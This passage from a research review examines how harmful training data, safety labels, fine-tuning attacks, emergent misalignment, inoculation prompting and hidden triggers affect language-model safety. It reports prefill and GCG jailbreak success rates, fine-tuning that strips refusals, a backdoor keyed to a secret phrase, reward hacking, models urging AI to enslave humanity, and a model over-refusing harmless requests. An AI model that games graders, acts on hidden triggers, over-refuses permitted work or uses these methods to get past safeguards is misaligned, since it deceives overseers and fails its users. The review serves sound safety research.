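SafeBeam needs accurate tag probabilities, which would explain why a model trained with tags from the beginning does best. It has had 600 billion tokens to learn what the tag means, while a model that starts at 60% has had 240 billion. Top-k sampling doesn't use the tag, so the result depends on what the model tends to write. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply if it has already learned ordinary language and facts, but no experiment in the study tests this directly.

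The GCG result doesn't fit the explanation for SafeBeam. Better tag probabilities should help against hostile prompts too, but the models with a later start resisted GCG much better.

The study also trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web text. The separation was clearest when guidance started at 0%, and adding tags made it clearer. The results with SafeBeam fit the mechanism that Li and colleagues propose for 4chan text, but with top-k sampling, the model with the clearest separation wasn't the safest. Clear separation seems to help mainly when the developer has a way to use it.

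Models that start guidance later also see less of it, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that timing must matter in its own right, because more guidance didn't consistently make the models safer. But an intermediate starting point could also work best if guidance helped up to a certain amount and then began to displace more useful text. A fairer test would give every model the same number of guidance tokens and change only their position. The error bars for top-k sampling also seem to reflect repeated sampling from the same model, so they don't show how much the results would differ with a second training run.

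Guidance continued until the end of pretraining in every model except the one at 100%. The results are therefore compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text protected a model only when it came last.

Starting earlier did not clearly reduce ability. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2% for a start at 0% and 36.1% for safe documents alone. Most of the difference came from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where the start at 0% scored 12.7% and safe documents alone scored 6.0%. This gain in knowledge may not be real, because the earlier study did not find it on the same test. In that study, safe documents alone scored 34.6%, and the version with rewritten text, refusals and moral education scored 33.3%.

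### Harmful answers from safe data

A second team argues that neither filtering nor rewriting is enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world to test this, called MedSafetyWorld. (They are not the team behind the 4chan experiment.) It contains 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented outcomes, some of which are unsafe. The training text states which drug causes which outcome, in either direction:

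| | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From drug to outcome | Drug A leads to lower blood pressure | Drug B leads to heart failure |
| From outcome to drug | Lower blood pressure can come from drug A | Heart failure can come from drug B |

Only the last kind of statement counts as harmful, because it tells someone how to cause heart failure. A model needs the statement above it to warn a patient about drug B.

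The team trained models with 135 million parameters from scratch on different versions of this text, then trained them to refuse the harmful questions. They tested two attacks, fine-tuning on harmless data and prefilling. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first word of the model's answer, which makes a refusal less likely. An attack counted as successful if the model named the right drug.

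| Training data | Prefill attack | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements about unsafe outcomes removed | near zero | near zero |

The paper gives the attack rates for the unfiltered model only in a chart, but the first row is enough for the main argument. The model in that row never read which drug to use to cause heart failure, but it could often work it out. It had learned that drug B causes heart failure, and it had learned from the statements about safe outcomes to go from an outcome back to a drug.

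Removing every mention of unsafe outcomes prevented this, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of these questions are about which drugs have unsafe effects, and the team had removed the answers from the training data. If a third of the questions were of this kind and the model got all of them wrong, while its accuracy on the rest stayed the same, its total accuracy would be about 49%. So the model probably lost little besides the knowledge that the team had removed. That loss still matters, because users can no longer get a warning about drug B from the model.

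The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret because the paper describes the data in two different ways. One passage describes safe questions that give an outcome and ask for a drug, and another describes statements that name a pair of drugs and then the outcome. The questions would train the model in exactly the skill the attack requires, so the test would be much harsher than fine-tuning on unrelated mathematics.

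### Why rewriting helped in one study and failed in the other

The two studies count different things as harm. Maini and colleagues measured whether a model goes along with a harmful request, and a judge can count an answer as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. In MedSafetyWorld, the harm is the correct answer itself. Rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so it can teach a model to treat a subject with care while teaching it the information an attacker wants. This could explain why rewriting did worse than filtering in MedSafetyWorld. The rewritten statements describe the unsafe outcome as dangerous, but they probably still link it to the drug, which gives the model another chance to learn the link.

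On this explanation, rewriting should work better for toxicity than for dangerous knowledge. A model trained on a calm account of a racist incident learns about racism without getting much practice at writing abuse, but a calm account of how to make a poison still contains the instructions. This is a prediction, because neither study measured toxicity.

The quality of the rewriting also differed. Maini and colleagues used 12 kinds of prompt to produce about 100 billion tokens, with explanations suited to each document. MedSafetyWorld used a template, and its models were less than a tenth of the size of theirs. A small model trained on an artificial vocabulary may be unable to learn why heart failure is bad, so a warning may be just more text for it to predict.

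The attacks also differed, since Maini and colleagues didn't report a prefill attack. Li, Tang and colleagues ran one on the finished model from *Safety Pretraining*, supplying the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. It succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 65.2% on their own baseline, which had ordinary pretraining and safety examples in post-training. Rewriting therefore gave little protection against this attack in a real language model either, even with refusals and moral education added.

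Nobody has yet run the experiment that would distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would start with one set of harmful documents and build four corpora with the same number of tokens, leaving the documents unchanged in the first, labelling them in the second, rewriting them in the third and replacing them with harmless text in the fourth. They could then train a model on each corpus and give every model the same tests for toxicity, compliance and dangerous knowledge.

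### Labels after the text

Li, Tang and colleagues propose a different kind of label. In their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, the model learns to judge what it has just written:

1. A program splits each training document into segments at sentence boundaries.
2. A small safety classifier judges each segment.
3. The program inserts the verdict after the segment, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe: Violent". An unsafe verdict comes with a token that tells the model to stop writing.
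4. Post-training uses the same format. Each answer begins with a verdict on the user's request, and further verdicts follow at regular intervals.

The position of a label affects how the model can use it. In conditional training, the label comes first and indicates what kind of text the model should write next. The harm tags in *Safety Pretraining* appear at random places, so a tag may come before the harmful passage it refers to. A label at the end of a segment always describes text the model has already seen. The model can therefore change course after it starts writing harmful text, without a special decoding method.

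In MedSafetyWorld, adding verdicts to the filtered text reduced the success of prefill attacks from 30.6% to 7.6% and the rate after fine-tuning from 43.2% to 2.2%. Accuracy on legitimate questions was 75.0%. The fine-tuning comparison may not be fair. Elsewhere the paper reports the 2.2% for a model whose fine-tuning data was mixed with some post-training data, including its verdicts, and it isn't clear whether post-training data was also mixed in for the filtered model.

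The team then trained ordinary language models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They added verdicts in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table shows attack success rates, judged by a language model. DirectHarm4, like AdvBench, is a set of harmful requests.

| Where the verdicts were | Prefill attack | GCG on DirectHarm4 | GCG on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
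| Neither stage | 65.2% | 19.1% | 44.0% |
| Pretraining only | 57.6% | 39.8% | 63.8% |
| Post-training only | 18.2% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Both stages | 6.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from post-training. Verdicts in post-training alone produced about 80% of the total reduction in attack success for prefill attacks, and nearly all of it for GCG. Verdicts in pretraining alone helped little, and GCG succeeded more often with them than with no verdicts. Li, Tang and colleagues say that the two stages have to match.

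Adding verdicts to pretraining does seem to improve the model's judgement. With verdicts in post-training only, the model recognised 61.0% of unsafe answers in a set of standard benchmarks. With verdicts in both stages, it recognised 87.6%, while its accuracy on safe answers fell from 98.6% to 93.9%. It also correctly identified fewer safe prompts, 55.7% compared with 65.9%. It apparently didn't refuse more in practice, because a judge rated 96.0% of its answers to ordinary requests as helpful, slightly more than for the baseline.

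Frequent verdicts worked best. In smaller models, prefill attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time when a verdict came after at most 100 words and 33.0% when it came after at most 1,000. Results for limits in between were uneven, with attacks succeeding most often, 39.4% of the time, at 300 words.

The attack success rate can be low even when users see harmful text. Under one of the paper's scoring rules, an attack fails if the model labels its own answer unsafe, even when the harmful part comes first. In one example, a user asked how to claim for children who don't exist. Under a prefill attack, the model wrote a sentence of advice, labelled it an illegal act and stopped. A company could hold back each segment until the model has labelled it, but a user who runs the model at home would see the advice.

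### Fine-tuning without the labels

Fine-tuning is the harder test of these methods, because new training data can teach a model to stop using its labels. Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GSM8K mathematics problems alone, on the same problems with 200 random post-training examples mixed in, or on the problems with verdicts added. They then measured attack success on DirectHarm4.

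| Model | Mathematics alone | With 200 post-training examples | With verdicts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdicts | 17.2% | 0.5% | 25.8% |
| Verdicts in pretraining only | 20.0% | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| Verdicts in post-training only | 60.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Verdicts in both stages | 41.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| *Safety Pretraining* model | 56.0% | 8.3% | 55.9% |

After fine-tuning on mathematics alone, the model with verdicts in both stages was much less safe than the baseline. It had apparently learned to rely on the verdicts, and fine-tuning on answers without them taught it to leave them out. The model with verdicts only in post-training did even worse, so including them in pretraining helped somewhat. The team tried to make the model less likely to forget the verdicts by adding a short hint about the next segment to each one, but attack success still rose from zero to 33.5% after fine-tuning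 on mathematics alone.

Mixing in 200 ordinary post-training examples, about 3% of the data, nearly solved the problem for every model except the one from *Safety Pretraining*. This included the baseline, which had no verdicts. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can therefore get most of the protection against benign fine-tuning by adding a small amount of data, without changing pretraining.

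Results were similar for deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded 80% to 85% of the time on every model when the fine-tuning data had no verdicts, and at most 0.1% of the time when verdicts were added, even on the baseline. The protection evidently came from the company labelling the harmful examples, and pretraining made no visible contribution. Someone who downloads a model has no reason to add such labels. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe protection for open models as a goal for future work.

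The bottom row of the table also conflicts with what Maini and colleagues reported for their own model. They found that it resisted benign fine-tuning far better than a model with ordinary pretraining, but in this test it did far worse. Decoding may be part of the reason, because the harm tags work much less well without SafeBeam and the new test may not have used it. The two models also had different post-training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Still, the result agrees with the weak resistance that *Deep Ignorance* found in models from the same project. The reported durability may therefore hold only under conditions close to the original test.

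The two teams also disagree about excessive caution. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. Li, Tang and colleagues found that the same model followed precise instructions only 13.1% of the time, compared with 27.4% for their baseline. It refused to help advertise nappies and to write an itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, the latter partly on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate for the trip. Post-training could be partly responsible, but a model trained on many refusals may well learn to refuse too readily.

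### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also guide a model with text that isn't based on a harmful document. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues compared two ways of improving how a model behaves when it acts as an AI system. One was to remove text about AI systems misbehaving, which is common in fiction and in commentary on AI risk. The other was to add synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well.

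The team gave the models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, scenarios in which an AI must choose between a good and a bad action. The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time, and adding the documents about good behaviour reduced this to 9%. Filtering also helped, but much less. Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not eliminate them.

One likely reason for the gap is that filtering removes bad examples without replacing them. A model trained on little text about AI systems still has to act, and it may behave as people or fictional characters do. An added document shows it what to do. This might also explain why the model that Maini and colleagues trained on only the safest documents improved once it was also trained on examples of how to respond to harm.

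The comparison is less informative about toxicity, because a model can choose well in a described scenario and still produce insults when continuing a hostile conversation. It also doesn't show how much harmful content the added documents need. Many of the most useful ones show an AI rejecting a harmful action. The model needs some exposure to harm if the rejected option is what makes these documents useful, but developers could avoid that exposure if documents that show only the good action work equally well.

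## Exposure during fine-tuning

Harmful data can also reach a model after pretraining, when a developer or a customer fine-tunes it. By then the model has usually had safety training, and a few harmful examples can undo most of it. But the same examples can have very different effects depending on the prompts that accompany them and the rest of the fine-tuning data.

### Losing safety training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models that OpenAI and Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The training data was either a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers, or Alpaca or Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share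 of answers rated 5.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.

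Ten fine-tuning examples can't contain the answers to 330 requests on 11 subjects, so most of what the models wrote must have come from earlier training. Fine-tuning mainly removed the refusals. This fits the view that post-training suppresses harmful behaviour without erasing it, and it shows that ten examples can be enough to undo the suppression.

A toxicity classifier would have missed most of the harmful examples. At a threshold of 0.7, the Perspective API flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful answers and Detoxify only 27, presumably because most of the answers gave harmful help in civil language. GPT-4 flagged all 100.

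Mixing examples of refusal into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original 1.8%. Adding 1,000 to the Alpaca dataset lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. Li, Tang and colleagues later got much better protection against benign fine-tuning with 200 examples. Their examples came from the model's own post-training data, while Qi and colleagues took refusals from another project, which may explain some of the difference.

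### Compliance and toxicity after benign fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the benign experiment with two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca and on Dolly, five times per dataset with different random seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe instructions it followed. In every case, the models followed substantially more of these instructions after fine-tuning.

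The size of the increase varied considerably between runs. After four passes through Dolly, one copy of the Llama model followed 73% of the unsafe instructions and another followed 82%, although only the random seed differed. This nine-point gap is larger than the one in Maini and colleagues' study, where the model trained on the safest documents did five points worse than the model trained on raw web text. The models and tests differ, but a five-point gap between single training runs is evidently weak evidence.

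Fraser and colleagues also measured toxicity, which few studies of this kind do. When a model complied with a request for hate speech, they scored its answer with the Perspective API. Average and maximum toxicity both rose for Mistral fine-tuned on Dolly. Llama's average toxicity changed much less, even though it followed more harmful requests than before. In one case, it technically complied with a request for hate speech but wrote something essentially harmless. So a model can lose much of its tendency to refuse without becoming much more abusive.

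In the same study, Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in the two datasets with ones Llama had written, and fine-tuning did far less damage. The questions and the training procedure were the same, so the damage from harmless data seems to come from answers unlike the model's own, which require larger changes to its weights.

### Emergent misalignment

Harmful fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training examples. Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it responded to a prompt for philosophical reflections with the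 claim that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They found it in several models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Nature Asia notes that it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks. One interpretation is that training on narrow misbehaviour teaches the model to act as a generally malicious character, and that it keeps doing so when it answers other questions.

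A control experiment supports this interpretation. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. This model showed no broad misalignment in their tests, which suggests that the insecure code alone did not cause the problem. What a model learns from harmful text therefore depends partly on what the surrounding text implies about the writer. Pretraining on rewritten documents and critiques is based on much the same idea.

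### Repair with good data

Fine-tuning on a small amount of good data might undo the damage caused by a small amount of bad data. Researchers at OpenAI proposed this in 2025, in work on the internal features that correspond to a model's personas. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested how complete such a repair is by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary questions with helpful and harmless answers.

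They measured the repair with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. With 10,000 good examples, almost none of the answers were misaligned. The model also did about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

They then asked the same eight questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as Python text, as in the insecure-code data. This time 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With eight questions, 100 answers each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers. So the repair left some misalignment, but very little, and all of it was in answers to two of the questions.

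Dubiński and colleagues tested only part of the repair's durability. They looked for prompts that would bring the misalignment back, but they didn't fine-tune the repaired models again. Later training on harmless data might restore more of the bad behaviour than a change of prompt does.

### Diluting the bad data

Repair worked much less well when the good and bad data were mixed. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful answers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers under the Python prompt.

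| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The models had learned to misbehave in contexts that resembled the bad examples, and for GPT-4o, reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly changed this. Without the Python prompt, the rate of misbehavior never exceeded 0.4% for GPT-4o or 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Someone who ran only the standard test would therefore wrongly conclude that a little good data had solved the problem.

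The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the team used recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the team changed the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Nobody seems to have looked for a similar effect in Li and colleagues' models. Neither of their toxicity tests uses prompts that look like 4chan posts. If the models learned in pretraining to associate abuse with the format of a forum thread, such prompts might bring back much of the abuse. Adding a few hundred of them to the evaluation would be an easy way to check.

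### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes a developer can't remove the bad part of the data. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* gives the example of a model that should learn to answer in French from examples that are all written in capitals. Every example contains both the wanted and the unwanted trait, so filtering out the examples in capitals would leave nothing to learn French from.

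In 2025, two teams proposed the same way around this problem. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* describes a toy experiment in which every training answer was in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

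A likely reason is that the instruction leaves training with little to change. If a model answers an English question in Spanish with a probability of 0.01, the choice of language adds $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6, to the loss on each example, and training can reduce that only by making the model more likely to answer in Spanish. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the choice adds just 0.05. Capitals still have a low probability, so the model learns to use them. Fraser and colleagues' experiment with Llama's own answers fits this explanation, since data to which a model already assigned a high probability also did less damage.

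Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings. In one, the training data contained code written to pass particular test cases without solving the problem, and the training prompts explicitly asked for such code. Across the four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the intended skills. *Inoculation Prompting* also applied the method to emergent misalignment. A model trained on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" later showed less misalignment in the standard tests.

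This supports the case for exposure, since it is evidence that a model can train on harmful examples without adopting the behaviour. It doesn't show that the examples made the model safer than it would have been without them. The benefit is that a developer can use the good parts of a flawed dataset.

The method also seems to need a more precise instruction when the data is more realistic. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a forum post by a researcher who trained models on realistic examples of cheating, reports that simple instructions did not cleanly reduce the resulting misalignment. The only instruction that worked was based heavily on the prompt used to generate the dataset. A developer who doesn't know exactly what is wrong with the data may therefore be unable to write a suitable instruction.

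### The training prompt as a trigger

Tests may also overstate how well inoculation works. If every bad example has the same system prompt, a model can learn to limit its bad behavior to inputs with that prompt. It will then do well in any test without the prompt, whatever the prompt says. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* makes this objection and applies it to research on emergent misalignment more generally.

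Dubiński and colleagues found strong evidence that a behaviour suppressed by inoculation can return when the training prompt is used again. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions answered as Adolf Hitler might have answered them, such as one about a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When asked its name in that format, the trained model said "Hitler" in 31% of its answers. The team then inoculated ten more models by training them with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1% of their answers. With it, the models on which inoculation had worked gave the name nearly every time, far more often than they would have without inoculation.

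Other prompts also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90% of answers for some models, though never for others. Even an instruction not to adopt unexpected characters revived it in many answers. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, since only prompts very similar to it revived the persona. Dubiński and colleagues take the two results as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

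Models fine-tuned on insecure code for legitimate purposes, the control that had seemed to explain emergent misalignment, can also be misaligned in ways the standard test misses. GPT-4.1 trained this way behaved well in that test, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned teaching materials. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. Including a legitimate purpose in the training prompts therefore reduces the harm, but in some models part of it still appears when a prompt refers to that purpose.

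Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models, where conditions are more favourable because a model trains on its own answers, usually with its reasoning included. To imitate these conditions, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under a system prompt that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the exact training prompt later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, and similar prompts produced none. When another model had written them, the exact prompt produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time. Adding reasoning to the training data also reduced misaligned answers. Neither change eliminated them, and training on the model's own answers gave no clear benefit with Qwen3-32B.

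In 2023, Qi and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo so that its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on ordinary requests and 63.3% on requests with a secret phrase. A safety test without the phrase would have revealed little of the problem. The newer experiments suggest that developers can accidentally produce a milder version of this effect while trying to make a model safer.

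### Homeopathic learning

In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported that clean data can strengthen a hidden trigger instead of weakening it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples of reward hacking and clean examples. In the reward-hacking examples, the assistant games the stated way of grading a task. Each came with an inoculation prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Every training set had 970 examples, and the team changed only the proportions of the two kinds.

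| Misaligned answers | Under the inoculation prompt | Under the normal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.3% | about 4% |
| Reward hacking only | 6.7% | about the same |
| 20% reward hacking, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The mixed set contains only about 194 examples of reward hacking, yet it led to more than twice as much misalignment as 970 such examples did. Each figure under the inoculation prompt is the average, over three runs, of the highest rate each run reached during training. Using the highest rates makes all of the figures look somewhat high, but it doesn't obviously inflate the mixture's figure more than the others.

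Inoculation still worked under the normal prompt. A company is unlikely to deploy a model with the inoculation prompt, so the 15.7% matters less than it first appears. The result for a new prompt, which resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't describe reward hacking, is more worrying. It produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the original model, and users might write something similar without meaning any harm.

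The effect depended on how closely the clean data resembled the bad data. When Alpaca replaced the model's own answers to similar tasks as the clean data, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 9.7%. With school mathematics problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with reward hacking alone. Clean data carefully matched to the bad data is therefore the riskiest kind in this setting.

The team found larger effects with harmless traits. In one experiment, they told a copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the new copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on only the original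 5,000 lists had no effect, so longer training doesn't explain the result. When the team removed the names, the model didn't learn to answer in German in any of nine settings.

### A regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a way of fitting data that also penalises large coefficients. In the German experiment, every poisoned example has two features, the number task and the name Michael. The model can attribute the trait to either one. Let $u$ be the weight it gives to the task and $t$ the weight it gives to the name. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fit minimises

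$$n_p(1-u-t)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,u^2 + c\,t^2.$$

The first term pushes the two weights to add up to 1 on poisoned examples, where the trait is present. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they penalise $u$, and $q$ measures how similar their task is to the one in the poisoned examples, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants $a$ and $c$ are penalties for changing the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task fills most of each example while the name is a single word, so a small change to how the model treats the task is enough to fit the data.

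Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\frac{u}{t} = \frac{c}{a+q\,n_c}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the name but not the number task, so $t$ determines how much of the trait appears. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration ($a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$) and 5,000 poisoned examples, the results are as follows:

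| Clean examples ($q = 1$) | $u/t$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, the model associates the trait almost entirely with the number task, so the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples include the task without the trait, so the model associates the trait with the name instead. Unrelated data has a $q$ near 0 and changes nothing.

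The same reasoning applies to inoculation. If the training data contains only reward hacking, the model can learn to associate cheating with the type of task. Adding similar tasks with honest answers leaves the inoculation prompt as the only predictor of cheating.

Clarke and colleagues treat this as a simplified hypothesis. They chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curves, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% is not evidence for the hypothesis. The formula also does not explain why Gemma-3-4b learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned examples with no clean data. The language-model experiments used only two small models, nearly always with fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, so it is uncertain whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in larger models.

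The formula helps explain why labels can make harmful text easier to control. Conditional training uses "good" and "bad" tokens to create the contrast that strengthened the trigger in these experiments. A reserved token is probably a safer cue than natural language, because a developer can block the token but can't block every ordinary sentence that resembles an inoculation prompt.

### Preventative steering

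A developer can apply the idea behind inoculation to a model's activations instead of its prompts. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice. In preventative steering, the developer adds this vector while fine-tuning the model on flawed data and removes it afterwards. Ordinary activation steering instead pushes the model away from the trait after training.

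Suppose a model's reading along the malice direction is normally 1, but must be 5 to make the training answers likely. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they add the other 4. If the developer instead adds 4 with a steering vector during training, the weights do not need to change in that direction. When the developer removes the vector after training, the reading returns to 1, and the finished model needs no steering.

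Since the vector never appears in the text, a user is less likely to reproduce the training condition by accident than with an inoculation prompt. But a hostile prompt that strongly activates malice might still act as a trigger, because it could put the model in much the same internal state as the added vector did, and the model has learned to give the flawed answers in that state. Researchers could test this by training models with and without the vector and comparing their responses to prompts that request the trait.

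Li and colleagues' argument about entanglement also extends to preventative steering. If the toxicity direction overlaps with words for minority groups, adding the toxicity vector during training also activates those words. Training may adjust the weights to compensate, and this adjustment would remain after the developer removed the vector, which could make the finished model less likely to mention these groups. A toxicity direction with less overlap would reduce this side effect. But the developer would first need a pretrained model that represents toxicity separately, and exposure to toxic text in pretraining is only one possible way to get one.

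### Fine-tuning on toxic text before detoxifying

Fine-tuning an ordinary base model on toxic text and then detoxifying it would take less compute than adding toxic text to pretraining, but there are reasons to doubt that it would help. The base model has already seen billions of tokens from which it could form a representation of toxicity. Short fine-tuning may mostly change how the model uses that representation. For example, after Tian and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests, new probes could still detect those requests.

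The repair experiment with GPT-4o used roughly the right order, with bad data first and good data second. The repaired model did slightly worse than the original under the Python prompt, so training on bad data first brought no benefit. But the original model scored 0%, so the experiment could only have shown harm or no difference.

A fair test would use a base model that is still fairly toxic, such as the Llama models that Li, Yong and Bach detoxified with DPO. One copy would train on toxic comments and another on the same number of harmless comments in the same style. Both would then get the same DPO training. Researchers would compare the two at equal loss, try prompts that resemble the toxic comments, and repeat the tests after fine-tuning both copies on harmless data. The last two steps matter most because conditional misalignment was hardest to see with standard prompts right after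 training.

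## What developers filter, and what the filters also remove

Controlled experiments have produced conflicting results on whether exposure makes a model easier to detoxify, but developers still have to decide what to include in their training data. Meta once defended light filtering partly because it expected safety training to be easier afterwards, which is close to the argument for exposure. Other developers describe their filters only briefly, if at all. Audits have found that common filters also discard a lot of harmless text, much of it by or about minorities.

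### Meta's argument for light filtering

In *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its second family of open models, Meta wrote that it had left out some websites with a lot of personal information and had done no additional filtering. It gave three reasons:

- A model that has read hate speech is more useful for tasks such as detecting it.
- Heavy filtering can accidentally erase some demographic groups.
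- The chat version of the model would need fewer examples in safety tuning.

The claim about safety tuning is the one that concerns controllability, but Meta offered little evidence for it. The report presents it as an observation, with no numbers and no comparison to a filtered model. The report also cites three studies, but none directly tests how many safety examples a model needs. Welbl and colleagues measured how filtering affects toxicity, Korbak and colleagues tested ways of labelling text, and Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how detoxification affects minority dialects.

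Meta found that its lightly filtered chat model learned safe behaviour quickly. The model's safe answers soon became more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human preferences after a few thousand demonstrations. A heavily filtered model might have needed just as few demonstrations.

Llama 2 is also a poor precedent for adding abuse on purpose. Meta scored a sample of its English documents with a hate-speech classifier, and about 0.2% scored 0.5 or more. The true share of documents containing abuse is probably higher, because Meta averaged the scores of each document's lines. A 100-line page where ten lines score 1 and the rest score 0 gets only 0.1. Even so, the share is probably far below the 10% that worked best for Li and colleagues.

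Although toxic documents made up only 0.2% of its corpus, Llama 2 may still have had plenty of exposure to toxic text. Meta trained it on two trillion tokens, so if toxic documents are of average length, they contain about four billion tokens, nearly twice the amount of 4chan text in Li and colleagues' best mixture.

### What other developers report

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models. The table shows how it classifies some of the best-known ones.

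| Model | Year of report | Treatment of harmful text before pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Not mentioned |
| Claude | 2023 | Not mentioned |
| Gemini | 2023 | Safety filtering under Google's own policies |
| Gemma | 2024 | Heuristics and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality text |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Meta detects toxic text but keeps it, and uses the information at a later stage |
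| Olmo | 2024 | A classifier trained on labelled comments, with the filter and corpus both public |

Most of these descriptions are too general to show whether a company removed abuse, sexual content or weapons knowledge, and readers can disagree about what they mean. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs use basic data filtering for safety, citing the Llama 3 report and documents from OpenAI and Google as examples.

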